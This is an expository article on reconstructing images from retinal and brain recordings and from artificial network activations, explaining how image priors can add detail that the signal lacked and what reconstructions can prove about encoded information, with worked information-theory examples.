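# Image Reconstruction from Neural Activity as Evidence of Encoded Information

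## What it means to reconstruct an image from neural signals

Image reconstruction from neural activity means using neurons' responses to infer the picture that caused them. Neuroscientists do this with the electrical pulses of cells in the retina and with brain scans. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside artificial neural networks, do much the same with the numbers a network computes as it processes an input. Researchers in both fields treat a good reconstruction as evidence of what the signal contained. If they recover a recognisable face, for example, they infer that the signal must have contained information about a face.

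Often that is correct. But most procedures that turn neural signals into pictures also use knowledge of what pictures usually look like, and this knowledge can add details that the signal didn't contain.

### Spikes and activations

Photoreceptors in the retina turn light into electrical signals. Bipolar cells pass these signals to retinal ganglion cells (RGCs), while horizontal and amacrine cells adjust them along the way. RGCs are the retina's only output neurons, as Yu, Liu and colleagues note in *Towards the Next Generation of Retinal Neuroprosthesis* (2020), so every visual signal the eye sends to the brain passes through them. Their long fibres form the optic nerve. Many end in the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a relay deep in the brain that sends the signals on to the visual cortex.

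A ganglion cell sends its signals as spikes, brief electrical pulses that look nearly alike but vary in timing. A spike train is the sequence of times at which one cell fired. For most calculations, researchers divide time into bins and count the spikes in each. *Decoding Visual Information From a Population of Retinal Ganglion Cells* (Warland, Reinagel and Meister, 1997) used 15-millisecond bins. In *Reconstruction of natural images from responses of primate retinal ganglion cells*, Brackbill, Rhoades and colleagues (2020) flashed photographs at pieces of macaque retina and kept only each cell's total spike count for the 150 milliseconds after each photograph appeared. The "response" to a photograph is then a list of a few hundred small whole numbers, from which researchers must reconstruct the image.

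Each cell reacts to light in only a small patch of the visual scene, its receptive field. To map these patches, Brackbill and colleagues showed the retina random flickering patterns and averaged the patterns that preceded each cell's spikes. ON cells fire when their patch brightens, and OFF cells fire when it darkens. The receptive fields of each cell type cover the scene like tiles, and the primate retina has at least 20 types, according to Kling, Brackbill and colleagues (2025) in *Cell-type specific repertoire of responses to natural scenes*.

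The artificial counterpart is simpler. A unit in an artificial network multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. In a small example from Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation*, a page of course notes, the incoming numbers are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and the first unit's weights are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, which gives a sum of 0.67. Another unit in the same layer has a sum of about −3.02. The function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so that unit outputs 0. The layer's activation is the vector of all its outputs, here 0.67, 1.57 and 0. Even this small layer loses information, because any negative sum would have produced the same zero, and nobody can recover that unit's original sum from the activation alone.

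### Encoding, decoding and Bayes' rule

The stimulus is whatever the experimenter shows to the eye or feeds to the network. It comes from a stimulus ensemble, the set of possible stimuli and their probabilities. An encoding model predicts the response from the stimulus. A decoder estimates the stimulus, or a description of it, from the response.

For a long time, neuroscience mostly studied encoding. Bialek, Rieke and colleagues, in *Reading a Neural Code*, object that an animal faces nearly the opposite problem, since it must work out from its spikes what is happening in front of it. That is a good reason to be interested in decoders, but it doesn't show that brains contain anything like a picture-drawing routine. Stanley, Li and Dan (1999), in *Reconstruction of Natural Scenes from Ensemble Responses in the Lateral Geniculate Nucleus*, say explicitly that faithful reconstruction need not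 be the brain's job.

Decoding is also the harder direction. Several stimuli can lead to the same response, and a real neuron seldom responds in exactly the same way twice. So the most that anyone can extract from a response is a probability for each candidate stimulus, which Bayes' rule supplies. With *s* for a stimulus and *r* for the response:

P(s | r) = P(r | s) × P(s) / P(r)

The likelihood, P(r | s), is the probability of the observed response if *s* had been the stimulus, and an encoding model provides it. The prior, P(s), is the probability of *s* before observing the response, and it is called an image prior when the candidates are pictures. The posterior, P(s | r), is the probability of *s* given the response. P(r) is the same for every candidate and only makes the probabilities add up to one.

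A blurred photograph in *Building the Gist of a Scene* (Oliva and Torralba, 2006) illustrates the rule. It keeps only the coarse pattern of light and dark, and viewers confidently agree that it shows a street with cars, buildings and the sky. The sharp version shows that the buildings are furniture, because the picture is a composite in which almost 30% of the pixels belong to an indoor scene.

The blur here corresponds to the neural response. A row of buildings and furniture with a similar outline would produce nearly the same blur, so the likelihood hardly separates them. The prior, however, strongly favours buildings. If a viewer has seen a thousand streets lined with buildings for every one lined with furniture (an invented number), and the likelihoods are equal, the posterior also favours buildings by a thousand to one. That ratio comes entirely from the prior, not from the photograph.

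Oliva and Torralba rightly do not regard this mistake as a defect of vision, because the same guess would be correct in almost any ordinary photograph. If the photograph showed real buildings with the same blur, the viewer would again say "buildings", this time correctly, but on exactly the same evidence, which still does not distinguish buildings from furniture. A correct answer therefore does not show that the signal contained what the answer describes, and this is a problem for reconstruction generally.

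### How reconstruction came to count as evidence

Warland and colleagues trace the approach to FitzHugh, who in 1957 passed the spike train of a cat's ganglion cell through a "statistical analyzer" whose yes-or-no output indicated whether a dim flash had occurred. Counting the spikes in a 30-millisecond window and comparing the count with a threshold worked well. Around 1990 Bialek and colleagues moved from yes-or-no to a continuous signal. They showed a blowfly a pattern that jittered sideways at random, recorded one motion-sensitive neuron, and reconstructed the pattern's velocity over time by adding a fixed waveform to the estimate for each spike. They were surprised that such a simple method worked, and said it let them quantify the information in the spikes "independent of assumptions regarding the structure of the code". That claim is fair with respect to the code, but the result does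 depend on what the fly was looking at, because the waveform came from averages over one particular stimulus ensemble.

Warland and colleagues applied the method to several ganglion cells at once in the salamander retina, using a uniform grey field of flickering brightness as the stimulus. They also gave the clearest explanation of why a decoder's output should count as evidence. Processing a signal cannot add mutual information about the stimulus (the average reduction in uncertainty about it), so the spikes must contain at least as much of this information as the decoder's output.

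In their main experiments, each new brightness value was an independent draw from a bell curve, so experience with flicker would not help anyone guess the next one. Natural scenes are more predictable, because neighbouring points tend to resemble each other and so do successive moments. Stanley and colleagues reconstructed films of natural scenes from 177 cells in the LGN of cats, with recognisable tree trunks and a human face, and described decoding as an "objective assessment" of the information available. They also explain that their filters drew on the statistics of natural scenes as well as on the properties of the cells. Their reconstructions of white noise, which has no such regularities, were much worse. They attributed this to white noise containing more information than natural scenes do. On that explanation, a predictable scene can be reconstructed with less information from the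 cells.

*Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014) extended image reconstruction to artificial networks. Mahendran and Vedaldi recorded the activation that one image produced in a network trained to classify photographs. They then started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the new image's activation matched the recorded one. A penalty on unnatural-looking images served as the prior. They concluded that several layers retain photographically accurate information.

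Their paper also contains a difficulty that the method has had ever since. Mahendran and Vedaldi write in the introduction that the procedure "captures only the information contained in the representation itself", but in the summary they credit the image priors with recovering "the low-level image statistics removed by the representation". If the network removed those statistics and the prior put them back, the reconstructed image shows something that the activation did not contain. Perhaps in the first passage they meant only what is particular to one image, and not what photographs have in common. Their own experiment shows how large the problem is, though. When they weakened the prior considerably, the new images still matched the deep layers' activations very accurately but barely resembled natural images.

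### The inference in four steps

The flies, salamanders, cats and classifiers all served the same argument, which goes like this:

1. A decoder takes the response and outputs an image.
2. The image resembles the stimulus.
3. So the response determined the image.
4. So the response carries what the image shows.

The first two lines are observations. A decoder will produce an image from any input in the right format, including a response to a different stimulus, so the existence of an image proves nothing. One can measure resemblance, although different measures capture different kinds of similarity. The two lines that begin with "so" are inferences, and a strong prior can undermine both.

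A reconstruction can resemble its stimulus even if the neural response did not determine the image, because the stimuli may resemble one another. Oliva and Torralba, in *The role of context in object recognition*, average hundreds of photographs with a frontal face at the centre, and the average shows the familiar arrangement of facial parts. If a decoder ignored the neurons and always output this average, and all the test pictures were centred faces, every reconstruction would resemble its stimulus to some degree.

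The last step can fail even when the response does affect the reconstruction. The same article by Oliva and Torralba includes a street scene with two ambiguous blobs, which observers report as a car and a pedestrian. The blobs have the same shape, but one is rotated by 90 degrees, and in a street scene an upright blob of that size looks like a person. A decoder that had learned this association might draw a sharp figure with a coat and legs. Rotating the blob would make the person disappear, so the signal does control the output. But the signal carried only the information that something upright was at roughly that location, and the decoder added the coat and legs from what it had learned about streets.

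Even a decoder so simple that it seems to have no prior still has one. Brackbill and colleagues reconstructed photographs by linear regression, in which each cell adds a fixed pattern of light and dark in proportion to its spike count. When they used a single cell, its pattern was on average 3.6 times as wide as its receptive field. The extra width came from the training photographs, in which a bright spot usually has bright surroundings.

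Brackbill and colleagues consider that extra width legitimate, and their reasoning is sound. A cell's response contains information about points outside its receptive field when the stimuli are natural images, but not when they are white noise. The information in a response therefore depends on both the neurons and the stimulus ensemble, and a claim about that information is incomplete unless it specifies both.

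### Retinas and networks

The two fields share this argument but work under different conditions. Retinal responses are noisy, and the spikes of ganglion cells shift by 5 to 10 milliseconds when the same stimulus is repeated. Electrodes also reach only some of the retina's cells. Warland and colleagues typically recorded 20 to 30 ganglion cells at a time, and Stanley and colleagues had to pool 11 experiments to get their 177 cells. Later recordings are larger, but the 936 cells that Kling and colleagues identified in three macaque recordings belonged to only 12 types.

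Researchers can rerun an artificial network exactly, on any input, as many times as they like. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) notes that they can record every neuron's response to arbitrarily many stimuli, without recording noise, and can return later to the same, unchanged neurons. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) likewise contrasts this access with the sparse, noisy and drifting measurements available from biological networks.

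When a reconstruction from the retina is poor, the missing detail may never have reached the ganglion cells. It may also have been lost in noise, been carried by cells that no electrode recorded, or been present in a form that the decoder could not use. Noise may matter less than one would expect. Brackbill and colleagues found that reconstruction quality hardly varied between repeated showings of the same photograph, and they attributed most of the variation to the structure of the images and the spacing of the cells. In an artificial network, the researcher has perfect data, which rules out noise and missing cells as explanations. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) treats this as a useful discipline, because researchers can no longer blame uncontrollable outside factors for gaps in their explanations.

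The prior still matters even when the data are perfect. A noiseless network produces exactly one activation for a given image, so the likelihood is 1 for every image that yields the recorded activation and 0 for all others. Under Bayes' rule, the relative probabilities of the matching images then depend only on the prior. Feeding a reconstruction back into the network easily confirms that it matches, but does not rule out other matching images. Mahendran and Vedaldi show five different reconstructions of a single photograph, made from the 1,000 numbers that their network computes near its end, and all five are practically equivalent as inputs to the network.

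## What a reconstruction can prove about encoded information

Warland and colleagues argue that spikes must contain at least as much information as a decoder's output. Their argument relies on a theorem of information theory that holds for every decoder, however elaborate. But the theorem concerns an average over many stimuli, and people usually judge reconstructions by looking at individual pictures.

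### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain an observer is about which stimulus will appear. If stimulus *x* has probability p(x), the entropy of the ensemble is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Eight equally likely pictures have an entropy of 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions can identify any one of them. If one of the eight appears 90% of the time and the other seven share the remaining 10% equally, the entropy is only 0.75 bits.

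A response usually leaves some uncertainty. H(X|R) is the entropy that remains, on average, for an observer who knows the response. Mutual information is the difference:

I(X;R) = H(X) − H(X|R)

Suppose a noiseless cell fires for pictures 1 to 4 and stays silent for pictures 5 to 8. When the pictures are equally likely, the cell's response reduces an observer's uncertainty from 3 bits to 2, so the mutual information is 1 bit. When picture 1 appears 90% of the time and the other seven are equally likely, the same cell provides only 0.32 bits, because the observer already expected it to fire. Cepeda-Humerez, Ruess and Tkačik (2019), in *Estimating information in time-varying signals*, note that information also depends on the inputs in signalling inside living cells.

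For a continuous quantity such as brightness, there is a simple formula for information when the stimulus and the noise are both normally distributed. If the response reduces the quantity's variance from V to v, it provides ½ log₂(V/v) bits about that quantity. A response that cuts the variance to a quarter therefore provides one bit.

Measuring I(X;R) directly is hard because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with the number of cells. *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding* (2026) avoids this problem by assuming that cells vary independently of one another once the stimulus is fixed. For 53 salamander retinal neurons responding to a moving bar, the information levels off quickly as the population grows. Some levelling off is unavoidable with a finite set of stimuli, since the information can't exceed H(X) however many cells are included. Without an assumption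 like independence, a decoder is often the practical way to learn anything about I(X;R).

### What a decoder cannot add

Let X̂ be the decoder's output. If the decoder receives nothing about the current stimulus except the response, then

I(X;X̂) ≤ I(X;R)

By the data processing inequality, a decoded stimulus cannot carry more information about the true stimulus than the neural response does. The decoder may use random numbers or have trained on a billion photographs, but neither adds information about which stimulus appeared on a given trial, because the random numbers are unrelated to the stimulus and the training ended before the trial began. *Temporal resolution of spike coding in feedforward networks* applies the inequality in the usual way, estimating the information between the true and decoded stimulus and treating the result as a lower bound on the information in the response.

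A learned prior can't create information about the stimulus, but it can supply most of the detail in a reconstruction. If a cell signals only whether a scene is bright or dark, a decoder could turn "bright" into a detailed beach at noon and "dark" into a detailed street at night. The output would contain at most one bit of information about the stimulus, however detailed it looked. If the stimulus ensemble contained only that beach and that street, the reconstruction would also be correct in every detail.

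A single reconstructed image can't establish even one bit of encoded information, because a decoder that ignores the neurons could match the stimulus by chance. The evidence has to come from how the decoder's outputs vary across many stimuli. The total amount of information also doesn't show what the information is about. Laquitaine, Azeglio and colleagues (2025) address that separate question in *Decomposing stimulus-specific sensory neural information via diffusion models*.

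Checking a reconstruction against the response is no better at exposing invented details in an eye than in an artificial network. In *An image reconstruction framework for characterizing initial visual encoding*, Zhang, Cottaris and colleagues (2022) simulated the responses of the eye's cones, the photoreceptors for colour vision, and reconstructed images from them with an explicit prior. They could change an image in infinitely many ways without altering its likelihood, and the set of such changes is called the null space. Giving the prior too little weight filled the reconstruction with noise and artefacts, while giving it too much faded the colours and made the image too smooth.

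The same problem arises outside the eye. In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) study any system that measures an image with added noise, including medical scanners. They prove that a decoder can add a false detail to a reconstruction only if the detail barely changes the measurement. They also prove a limit on how large the false detail can be, provided that the decoder's outputs are realistic and fit the measurement. The limit depends on how much two realistic images can differ while both fitting the same measurement, and therefore on which images count as realistic.

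This is reassuring about large errors, but it also means that a check against the data would miss the false details that survive. Iagaru and colleagues cite a study of accelerated MRI scans in which image quality matched or exceeded that of standard scans in 95.7% of sequences, but 84.8% of sequences contained new artefacts. *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (2020) splits a reconstruction's errors into a part that the measurement constrains and a part in the null space. Enforcing agreement with the data can repair only the first part.

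### Two pixels and one cell

A very small example makes it possible to calculate all of this exactly. An image has two pixels, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. One cell responds to pixel 1 and is blind to pixel 2:

R = X₁ + noise, with noise variance 0.25

The variance of the response is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. The decoder with the smallest average squared error multiplies the response by a fixed weight for each pixel, equal to the pixel's covariance with the response divided by 1.25. For pixel 1, the covariance is 1, so the weight is 0.8. The decoder explains 1²/1.25 = 80% of the pixel's variance and leaves an average squared error of 0.2. The response therefore carries ½ log₂(1/0.2) = 1.16 bits of information about the pixel.

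The cell receives no input from pixel 2, so the covariance of 0.9 between its response and that pixel comes entirely from the correlation between the pixels. With a weight of 0.72, the decoder still reconstructs pixel 2 fairly well, explaining 0.9²/1.25 = 64.8% of the variance and leaving an error of 0.352. The information is ½ log₂(1/0.352) = 0.75 bits.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the response | 0.8 | 0.72 |
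| Variance explained | 80% | 64.8% |
| Average squared error | 0.2 | 0.352 |
| Information in the response | 1.16 bits | 0.75 bits |
| Error of the same decoder on uncorrelated pixels | 0.2 | 1.648 |

The two amounts of information don't add up to 1.91 bits. For someone who already knows pixel 1, the response adds nothing about pixel 2:

I(X₂;R | X₁) = 0

The response therefore provides 1.16 bits about the whole image, and the 0.75 bits about pixel 2 are part of them.

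The reconstruction of pixel 2 is always exactly 0.9 times the reconstruction of pixel 1, because 0.72 = 0.9 × 0.8. If an unusual image has a sharp edge, with pixel 1 at +1 and pixel 2 at −1, the average reconstruction is 0.8 for pixel 1 and 0.72 for pixel 2, so the edge disappears. Losing the edge hardly affects the average score, because such images are rare in the ensemble.

The last row of the table gives this decoder's results when the pixels are uncorrelated. Its estimate of pixel 2 still has a variance of 0.72² × 1.25 = 0.648, but is now uncorrelated with the pixel. This variance adds to the pixel's own variance of 1, so the error is 1.648. Ignoring the cell and always guessing the mean would give an error of 1. The decoder reconstructs pixel 1 as accurately as before.

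So far the decoder has output its best estimate, which has less contrast than a real image. Many modern decoders are designed to produce realistic images instead. The simplest way to produce one is to draw a sample from the posterior. In the example, the decoder adds noise with variance 0.352 to its estimate of pixel 2. The pixel then varies as much as it does in real images, but the error doubles to 0.704.

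If the correlation between the pixels were 0.3, the response would explain only 7.2% of the variance of pixel 2, and the random draw would supply the other 92.8%. The samples would still look exactly like images from the ensemble, so their realism doesn't show how much of a picture came from the signal.

### Two senses of "encoded"

Whether the cell encodes pixel 2 depends on what "encodes" means. Within this ensemble, the cell's response is informative about pixel 2, but pixel 2 doesn't drive the response. If an experimenter holds pixel 1 fixed and changes pixel 2, the cell's response doesn't change.

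Both senses are legitimate. Brackbill and colleagues rely on the first when they defend their decoder's use of points outside a cell's receptive field, and an animal that saw only images from this ensemble could use the 0.75 bits as well as the decoder does. But someone who wants to know what the cell responds to, or whether to trust a reconstruction of an unusual image, needs the second sense. Readers can be misled if they assume a researcher has established the second when the evidence supports only the first.

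A standard measure for the second sense is Fisher information, which describes how sensitive the response is to a tiny change in the stimulus. In the example it is 1/0.25 = 4 for pixel 1 and 0 for pixel 2, whatever the correlation. But it can't replace mutual information. *A multi-scale information geometry reveals the structure of mutual information* (Azeglio, Laquitaine and colleagues, 2026) compares two model neurons. One neuron's average response rises steadily with the stimulus, while the other's rises to a peak and then falls at the same rate. The curves are equally steep everywhere, so the Fisher information is identical. But the second neuron has the same average response to pairs of stimuli on opposite sides of its peak, so it provides less mutual information.

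Correlations between pixels make it hard to establish which ones drive a cell. If two pixels had a correlation of exactly 1 across a set of images, no recording made with those images could show which one the cell responds to. Azeglio and colleagues note a milder version of this problem in real data, where natural images poorly constrain an encoding model in the directions in which they seldom vary. The fitted model still predicts how the cell will respond to changes in those directions, but the data hardly support these predictions.

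Zhang and colleagues provide a more realistic example of one measurement standing in for another. The human retina has three types of cone, and two of them, L and M, respond to largely overlapping ranges of wavelengths. In the simulations, changing the proportions of L and M cones over a nearly tenfold range had little effect on the average reconstruction error for natural images. The proportions mattered more for artificial images with weaker correlations between colours. Results from natural images alone would therefore support the conclusion that both types are hardly needed to reconstruct natural images, but not that they are hardly needed for colour vision in general.

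Laquitaine and colleagues propose a way to divide the total information among the pixels using denoisers, networks that restore noisy images. They add noise to an image and compare two restorations, one that uses the neural response and one that doesn't. Each pixel's share is proportional to a weighted sum, over all noise levels, of the squared difference between the two restorations at that pixel. In the two-pixel example, their formula assigns 0.83 bits to pixel 1 and 0.33 bits to pixel 2, which add up to the correct total of 1.16.

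The unseen pixel gets a nonzero score because their rules require a score of zero only for features statistically independent of the response. The score measures what is "encoded" in the first sense, adjusted so that no information is counted twice. With 49 simulated neurons and handwritten digits, this measure concentrated the information along the edges of the digits, whereas Fisher information produced blobs centred on the receptive fields. The map shows where the response changes what a well-informed observer would believe, not which pixels the cells respond to directly.

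### Turning a decoder into a number of bits

To get a number out of the data processing inequality, one needs a decoder that assigns a probability to every possible image instead of outputting only one. Write q(x|r) for that probability. Barber and Agakov showed in 2003 that

I(X;R) ≥ H(X) + E[log₂ q(x|r)]

where E is the average over pairs of stimuli and responses. The second term is high when the decoder gives the true image a high probability. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, explain that the gap between the two sides is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true posterior and the decoder's version of it. This divergence measures how far apart two distributions are and is never negative. A bad decoder can therefore only lower the bound.

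For example, the best decoder for pixel 1 reaches the full 1.16 bits. For pixel 2 in the uncorrelated images, suppose the old decoder assigns probabilities in a bell curve of variance 0.352 around its estimate. The bound is then −1.9 bits. Since mutual information is never negative, this bound is correct but uninformative, though it doesn't overstate the cell's information about the pixel.

This safety depends on knowing H(X), the entropy of the stimuli. Experimenters know it when they generate flickering noise or draw pictures at random from a fixed list, but nobody knows it for natural photographs. Poole and colleagues point out that one can still compare two responses to the same stimuli, because H(X) is the same for both. Nash, Kushman and Williams (2019), in *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models*, accordingly report their results for image classifiers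 only up to the unknown constant H(X).

One could instead estimate H(X) with a second model that assigns probabilities to images without using the neural responses. On average, an imperfect model always overestimates the entropy, because it assigns real images lower probabilities than it should. This error makes the cells appear to provide more information than they do, and the overestimate grows as the model of the prior gets worse.

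Suppose someone models the two-pixel images as if the pixels were independent. This overestimates the entropy by ½ log₂(1/0.19), or 1.20 bits, so the working cell appears to provide 2.36 bits, about twice the true amount. If the cell is dead, and the decoder ignores its response but accounts for the correlation between pixels, the estimate is 1.20 bits even though the cell provides no information. The decoder has a more accurate model of images than the one used to calculate the entropy, and the calculation counts the difference as neural information. The same thing could happen on a larger scale if a researcher compared a powerful pretrained decoder with a crude model of the prior.

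McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, confirm that a difference between two such estimates is neither a lower nor an upper bound. They still recommend it, because guaranteed bounds are severely limited. A method that must be reliable for every possible distribution can almost never certify more than 2 ln N + 5 nats from N samples (one nat is about 1.44 bits). For 10,000 samples, that is about 34 bits. A population of cells responding to photographs might well provide more, so a researcher has to accept either this low limit or some assumptions about the images. Neither choice seems unreasonable to me, but a published figure of several hundred bits will always depend on such assumptions.

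Using one model for both terms is a partial remedy, because its errors tend to cancel. The method of Laquitaine and colleagues compares two denoisers, one that estimates the prior and one that estimates the posterior. Azeglio and colleagues, a group with many of the same members, later warned of a "mismatch bias" from subtracting the outputs of separately trained models. Their own method compares one denoiser's outputs for two different responses.

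### Why good pictures can be cheap

Researchers more often report how closely their reconstructions resemble the stimuli than how many bits they recovered. Claude Shannon's rate-distortion theory connects the two. For a given stimulus ensemble and error measure, it specifies the minimum mutual information between stimulus and reconstruction that any system needs to achieve a given average error. By the data processing inequality, the neural response must carry at least as much information about the stimulus as the reconstruction does. If the average error is D, the response must therefore carry at least the minimum information needed to achieve D.

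That amount can be small when the ensemble is predictable. If the two pixels were independent, errors of 0.2 and 0.352 would require 1.16 + 0.75 = 1.91 bits. When their correlation is 0.9, the cell achieves the same errors with 1.16 bits. Equally accurate pictures can therefore be evidence of different amounts of information.

The effect is far larger for photographs. Suppose that every test image belongs to one of 40 equally likely categories, such as surfers, giraffes and kitchens, and that a generator can draw a convincing example of each. Identifying the category takes log₂ 40 ≈ 5.3 bits, while storing an uncompressed colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels takes about 1.6 million bits. A decoder that obtained only 5.3 bits per trial from the neural activity could therefore have the generator draw a sharp, detailed giraffe whenever the stimulus was a giraffe.

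A decoder can look impressive while extracting even less than the 5.3 bits needed to identify one of 40 equally likely categories. *Population coding strategies in human tactile afferents* computes information from a table of how often a decoder gives each answer for each stimulus, and notes that the result can't exceed the entropy of the stimulus set. By the same calculation, a decoder that picks the right category out of 40 half the time, with its mistakes spread evenly over the rest, has extracted only 1.7 bits. Half of its pictures would still show the right category, compared with 2.5% by chance.

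*On the Separability of Information in Diffusion Models* (2025) finds that small details make up a sizeable share of an image's total information, because getting them right requires very tight relationships between neighbouring pixels. A generator fills in such details from its prior, which makes the picture look finished. Viewers tend to notice the subject first, and few will compare the spots on a reconstructed giraffe with those on the original.

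A category decoder can still be useful. If the responses come from an unfamiliar brain area, finding 5.3 bits of information about the category may be an interesting discovery, but it would be a mistake to present it as a photographic reconstruction.

All these arguments assume that the stimulus affects the reconstruction only through the neural response. Selecting among the decoder's outputs can break this condition, even if the decoder itself receives only the response. Suppose the decoder produces five candidate pictures for each trial, and someone keeps the one closest to the true stimulus. This choice depends on the stimulus, so it can add up to log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits of information about it per picture. The final output can then contain as much as I(X;R) + 2.3 bits about the stimulus, and the inequality no longer guarantees that all of it came from the neurons.

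With 40 equally likely categories, 2.3 bits is more than two-fifths of the 5.3 bits needed to identify the right one. Even if the cell were dead and the five categories were chosen at random, at least one candidate would be right in 1 − (39/40)⁵ = 12% of trials, compared with 2.5% for a single guess. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) identify a published brain-scan study that selected its pictures in this way.

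### What a poor reconstruction leaves open

Although a good reconstruction sets a minimum on the encoded information, a bad one shows very little by itself. The data processing inequality allows I(X;X̂) to be zero however large I(X;R) is.

Suppose a pixel is bright (+1) or dark (−1) with equal probability, and two cells also respond with +1 or −1. Cell A responds at random. Cell B gives the same response as cell A when the pixel is bright and the opposite response when it is dark. Neither cell alone carries any information about the pixel. Because neither response is correlated with the pixel, no weighted sum of the two is either, so linear regression would explain 0% of the variance and output uniform grey. Yet multiplying the two responses recovers the pixel exactly, so together they provide one bit.

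The example shows that a failed decoder can't prove that information is absent, although real cells are unlikely to behave this way. Proving absence requires an upper bound on the mutual information. Poole and colleagues describe a bound that requires the probability of each response to each stimulus. A researcher can compute an artificial network's response, but for a retina the probabilities have to come from a fitted encoding model, so the bound is only as reliable as the fit.

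Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, take a different approach and measure the information that a limited observer can use. Their main example is an encrypted message. In Shannon's sense it contains full information about the sender's plans, since unlimited computation would reveal them, but an eavesdropper who can't break the code learns nothing. To formalise this, they fix a family V of permitted decoders. In the notation used here, usable information is

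I_V(R→X) = H_V(X) − H_V(X|R)

H_V(X|R) is the lowest average of −log q(x|r) that any decoder in the family V can achieve, and H_V(X) is the lowest average when the decoders receive no response. If V contains every possible decoder, the usable information equals the mutual information. If V contains only linear decoders with Gaussian errors of a fixed size, it equals the variance of the stimulus times R², the proportion of variance explained. In the example with cells A and B, the usable information is zero for linear decoders and positive for a family that can also multiply the two responses.

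Computation can increase usable information. In the example, a linear decoder succeeds if it receives the product of the responses. Xu and colleagues describe this increase as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) states more carefully that processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use. The mutual information in the example is one bit both before and after the multiplication.

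Usable information also gives a dead cell a score of exactly zero, as it does any response that is independent of the stimulus. This is because both terms use the same family of decoders, and Xu and colleagues require that family to include decoders that ignore the response. But usable information is not a lower bound on mutual information. In the linear case, recording the same brightness in numbers twice as large quadruples the score but leaves the mutual information unchanged. The score measures how much the response helps a particular kind of decoder, so it is hard to interpret without a description of that decoder.

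For artificial networks, usable information may be a more useful measure than mutual information. If a network has no noise and no two images in a finite test set produce the same activation at some layer, the mutual information between the images and that layer's activations equals H(X), its maximum. This may be true of many layers, even if the image is easy to decode from the first and very hard to decode from the last. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a highly nonlinear representation can have high total information but low usable information. When reconstructions from such a network get worse with depth, the images may have become harder to decode without any loss of information.

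## Retinal decoders trained by regression

Most retinal decoders are trained by regression. Researchers show a retina many pictures, record its responses, and find the weights that reconstruct the pictures from the responses with the smallest average error. They don't specify a prior, but the training pictures introduce one implicitly, and how easily a researcher can identify it depends on the decoder.

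### The prior in a linear decoder

Brackbill and colleagues used the simplest kind of regression decoder. They flashed greyscale photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, for 100 milliseconds each, with 400 milliseconds of plain grey in between. Their main analysis covers 15 recordings from nine macaques and uses ON and OFF parasol cells. Some analyses add midget cells, which have smaller receptive fields and sit closer together.

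Put the spike counts in a table R, with a row for each photograph and a column for each cell. Put the photographs in a table S, with a row for each photograph and a column for each pixel, and subtract each column's average in both tables. The decoder estimates S as RW, where W holds one weight for every pairing of a cell with a pixel. The weights with the smallest squared error on the training photographs are

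W = (RᵀR)⁻¹RᵀS

Each row of W, laid out as an image, is one cell's reconstruction filter, the fixed pattern that the cell contributes to a reconstruction. Reconstructions of photographs not used in training had an average correlation of 0.76 with the originals.

The prior enters through RᵀS. Each row of this product is a sum of all the training photographs, each weighted by how far one cell's spike count for that photograph was above or below the cell's average. If cells simply added up the light in their receptive fields, R would equal SK plus noise, with one receptive field in each column of K, and RᵀS would be roughly KᵀSᵀS. K describes the retina, while SᵀS describes, up to a constant, how strongly each pair of pixels varies together in the training photographs.

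For cells like that, and for noise and pixel values that follow bell curves, RW is the average of the posterior under a prior that contains only the pixels' means and covariances. This prior is weak because it makes neighbouring points similar but doesn't describe objects such as faces or animals.

With a single cell, RᵀR is one number, so the filter has the same shape as that cell's row of RᵀS. This is why the filters fitted to single cells were about 3.6 times as wide as the receptive fields. With more cells, (RᵀR)⁻¹ corrects each filter for the cells that tend to fire at the same time. Once the regression included a cell's six nearest neighbours of the same type, the width fell to about 1.3 times the receptive field. Similarly, in the two-pixel example, adding an equally noisy cell for pixel 2 cuts the first cell's weight on that pixel from 0.72 to 0.30.

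Adding neighbouring cells to the regression removed most of the extra width from the parasol cells' filters, even though each cell's own spikes were the same in both calculations. The extra width therefore can't come mainly from cells responding differently to photographs than to the white noise that Brackbill and colleagues used to measure receptive fields. *Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells between Artificial and Natural Stimuli* (2026) does report larger receptive-field centres under natural stimuli for midget cells, though not for the other types it covers.

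To find out what the remaining structure contributes, Brackbill and colleagues rebuilt the photographs using each cell's receptive field, rescaled for the best fit, in place of its filter. They report a 24% loss in performance and a 0.12 drop in correlation. These figures don't obviously match, since 0.12 is only 16% of 0.76, so the drop in correlation is safer to quote. Most of the loss was in the coarse pattern of light and dark. The pictures also became rougher, and the arrangement of the cells was visible in them.

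Part of that loss comes from the filters' correction for correlated firing rather than from the image prior. But the prior also influences the filters' shape. They have broad horizontal and vertical structure, a known feature of natural scenes, and they extend to fill gaps between receptive fields. The filters covered 78% of the pixels exactly once, compared with 62% for the receptive fields. Simply enlarging the receptive fields lowered their figure to 57%, because they overlapped more.

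Even with the fitted filters, the reconstructions are blurry. Brackbill and colleagues blurred each photograph to the resolution of the parasol cells' receptive fields and compared it with the average reconstruction across repeated showings. The reconstruction had a correlation of 0.91 with the blurred photograph and 0.78 with the original. The reconstruction and the blurred photograph also differed from the original in similar ways, with a correlation of 0.83 between their errors. This makes a linear decoder fairly safe to interpret, because it mostly loses detail and has little capacity to add false detail.

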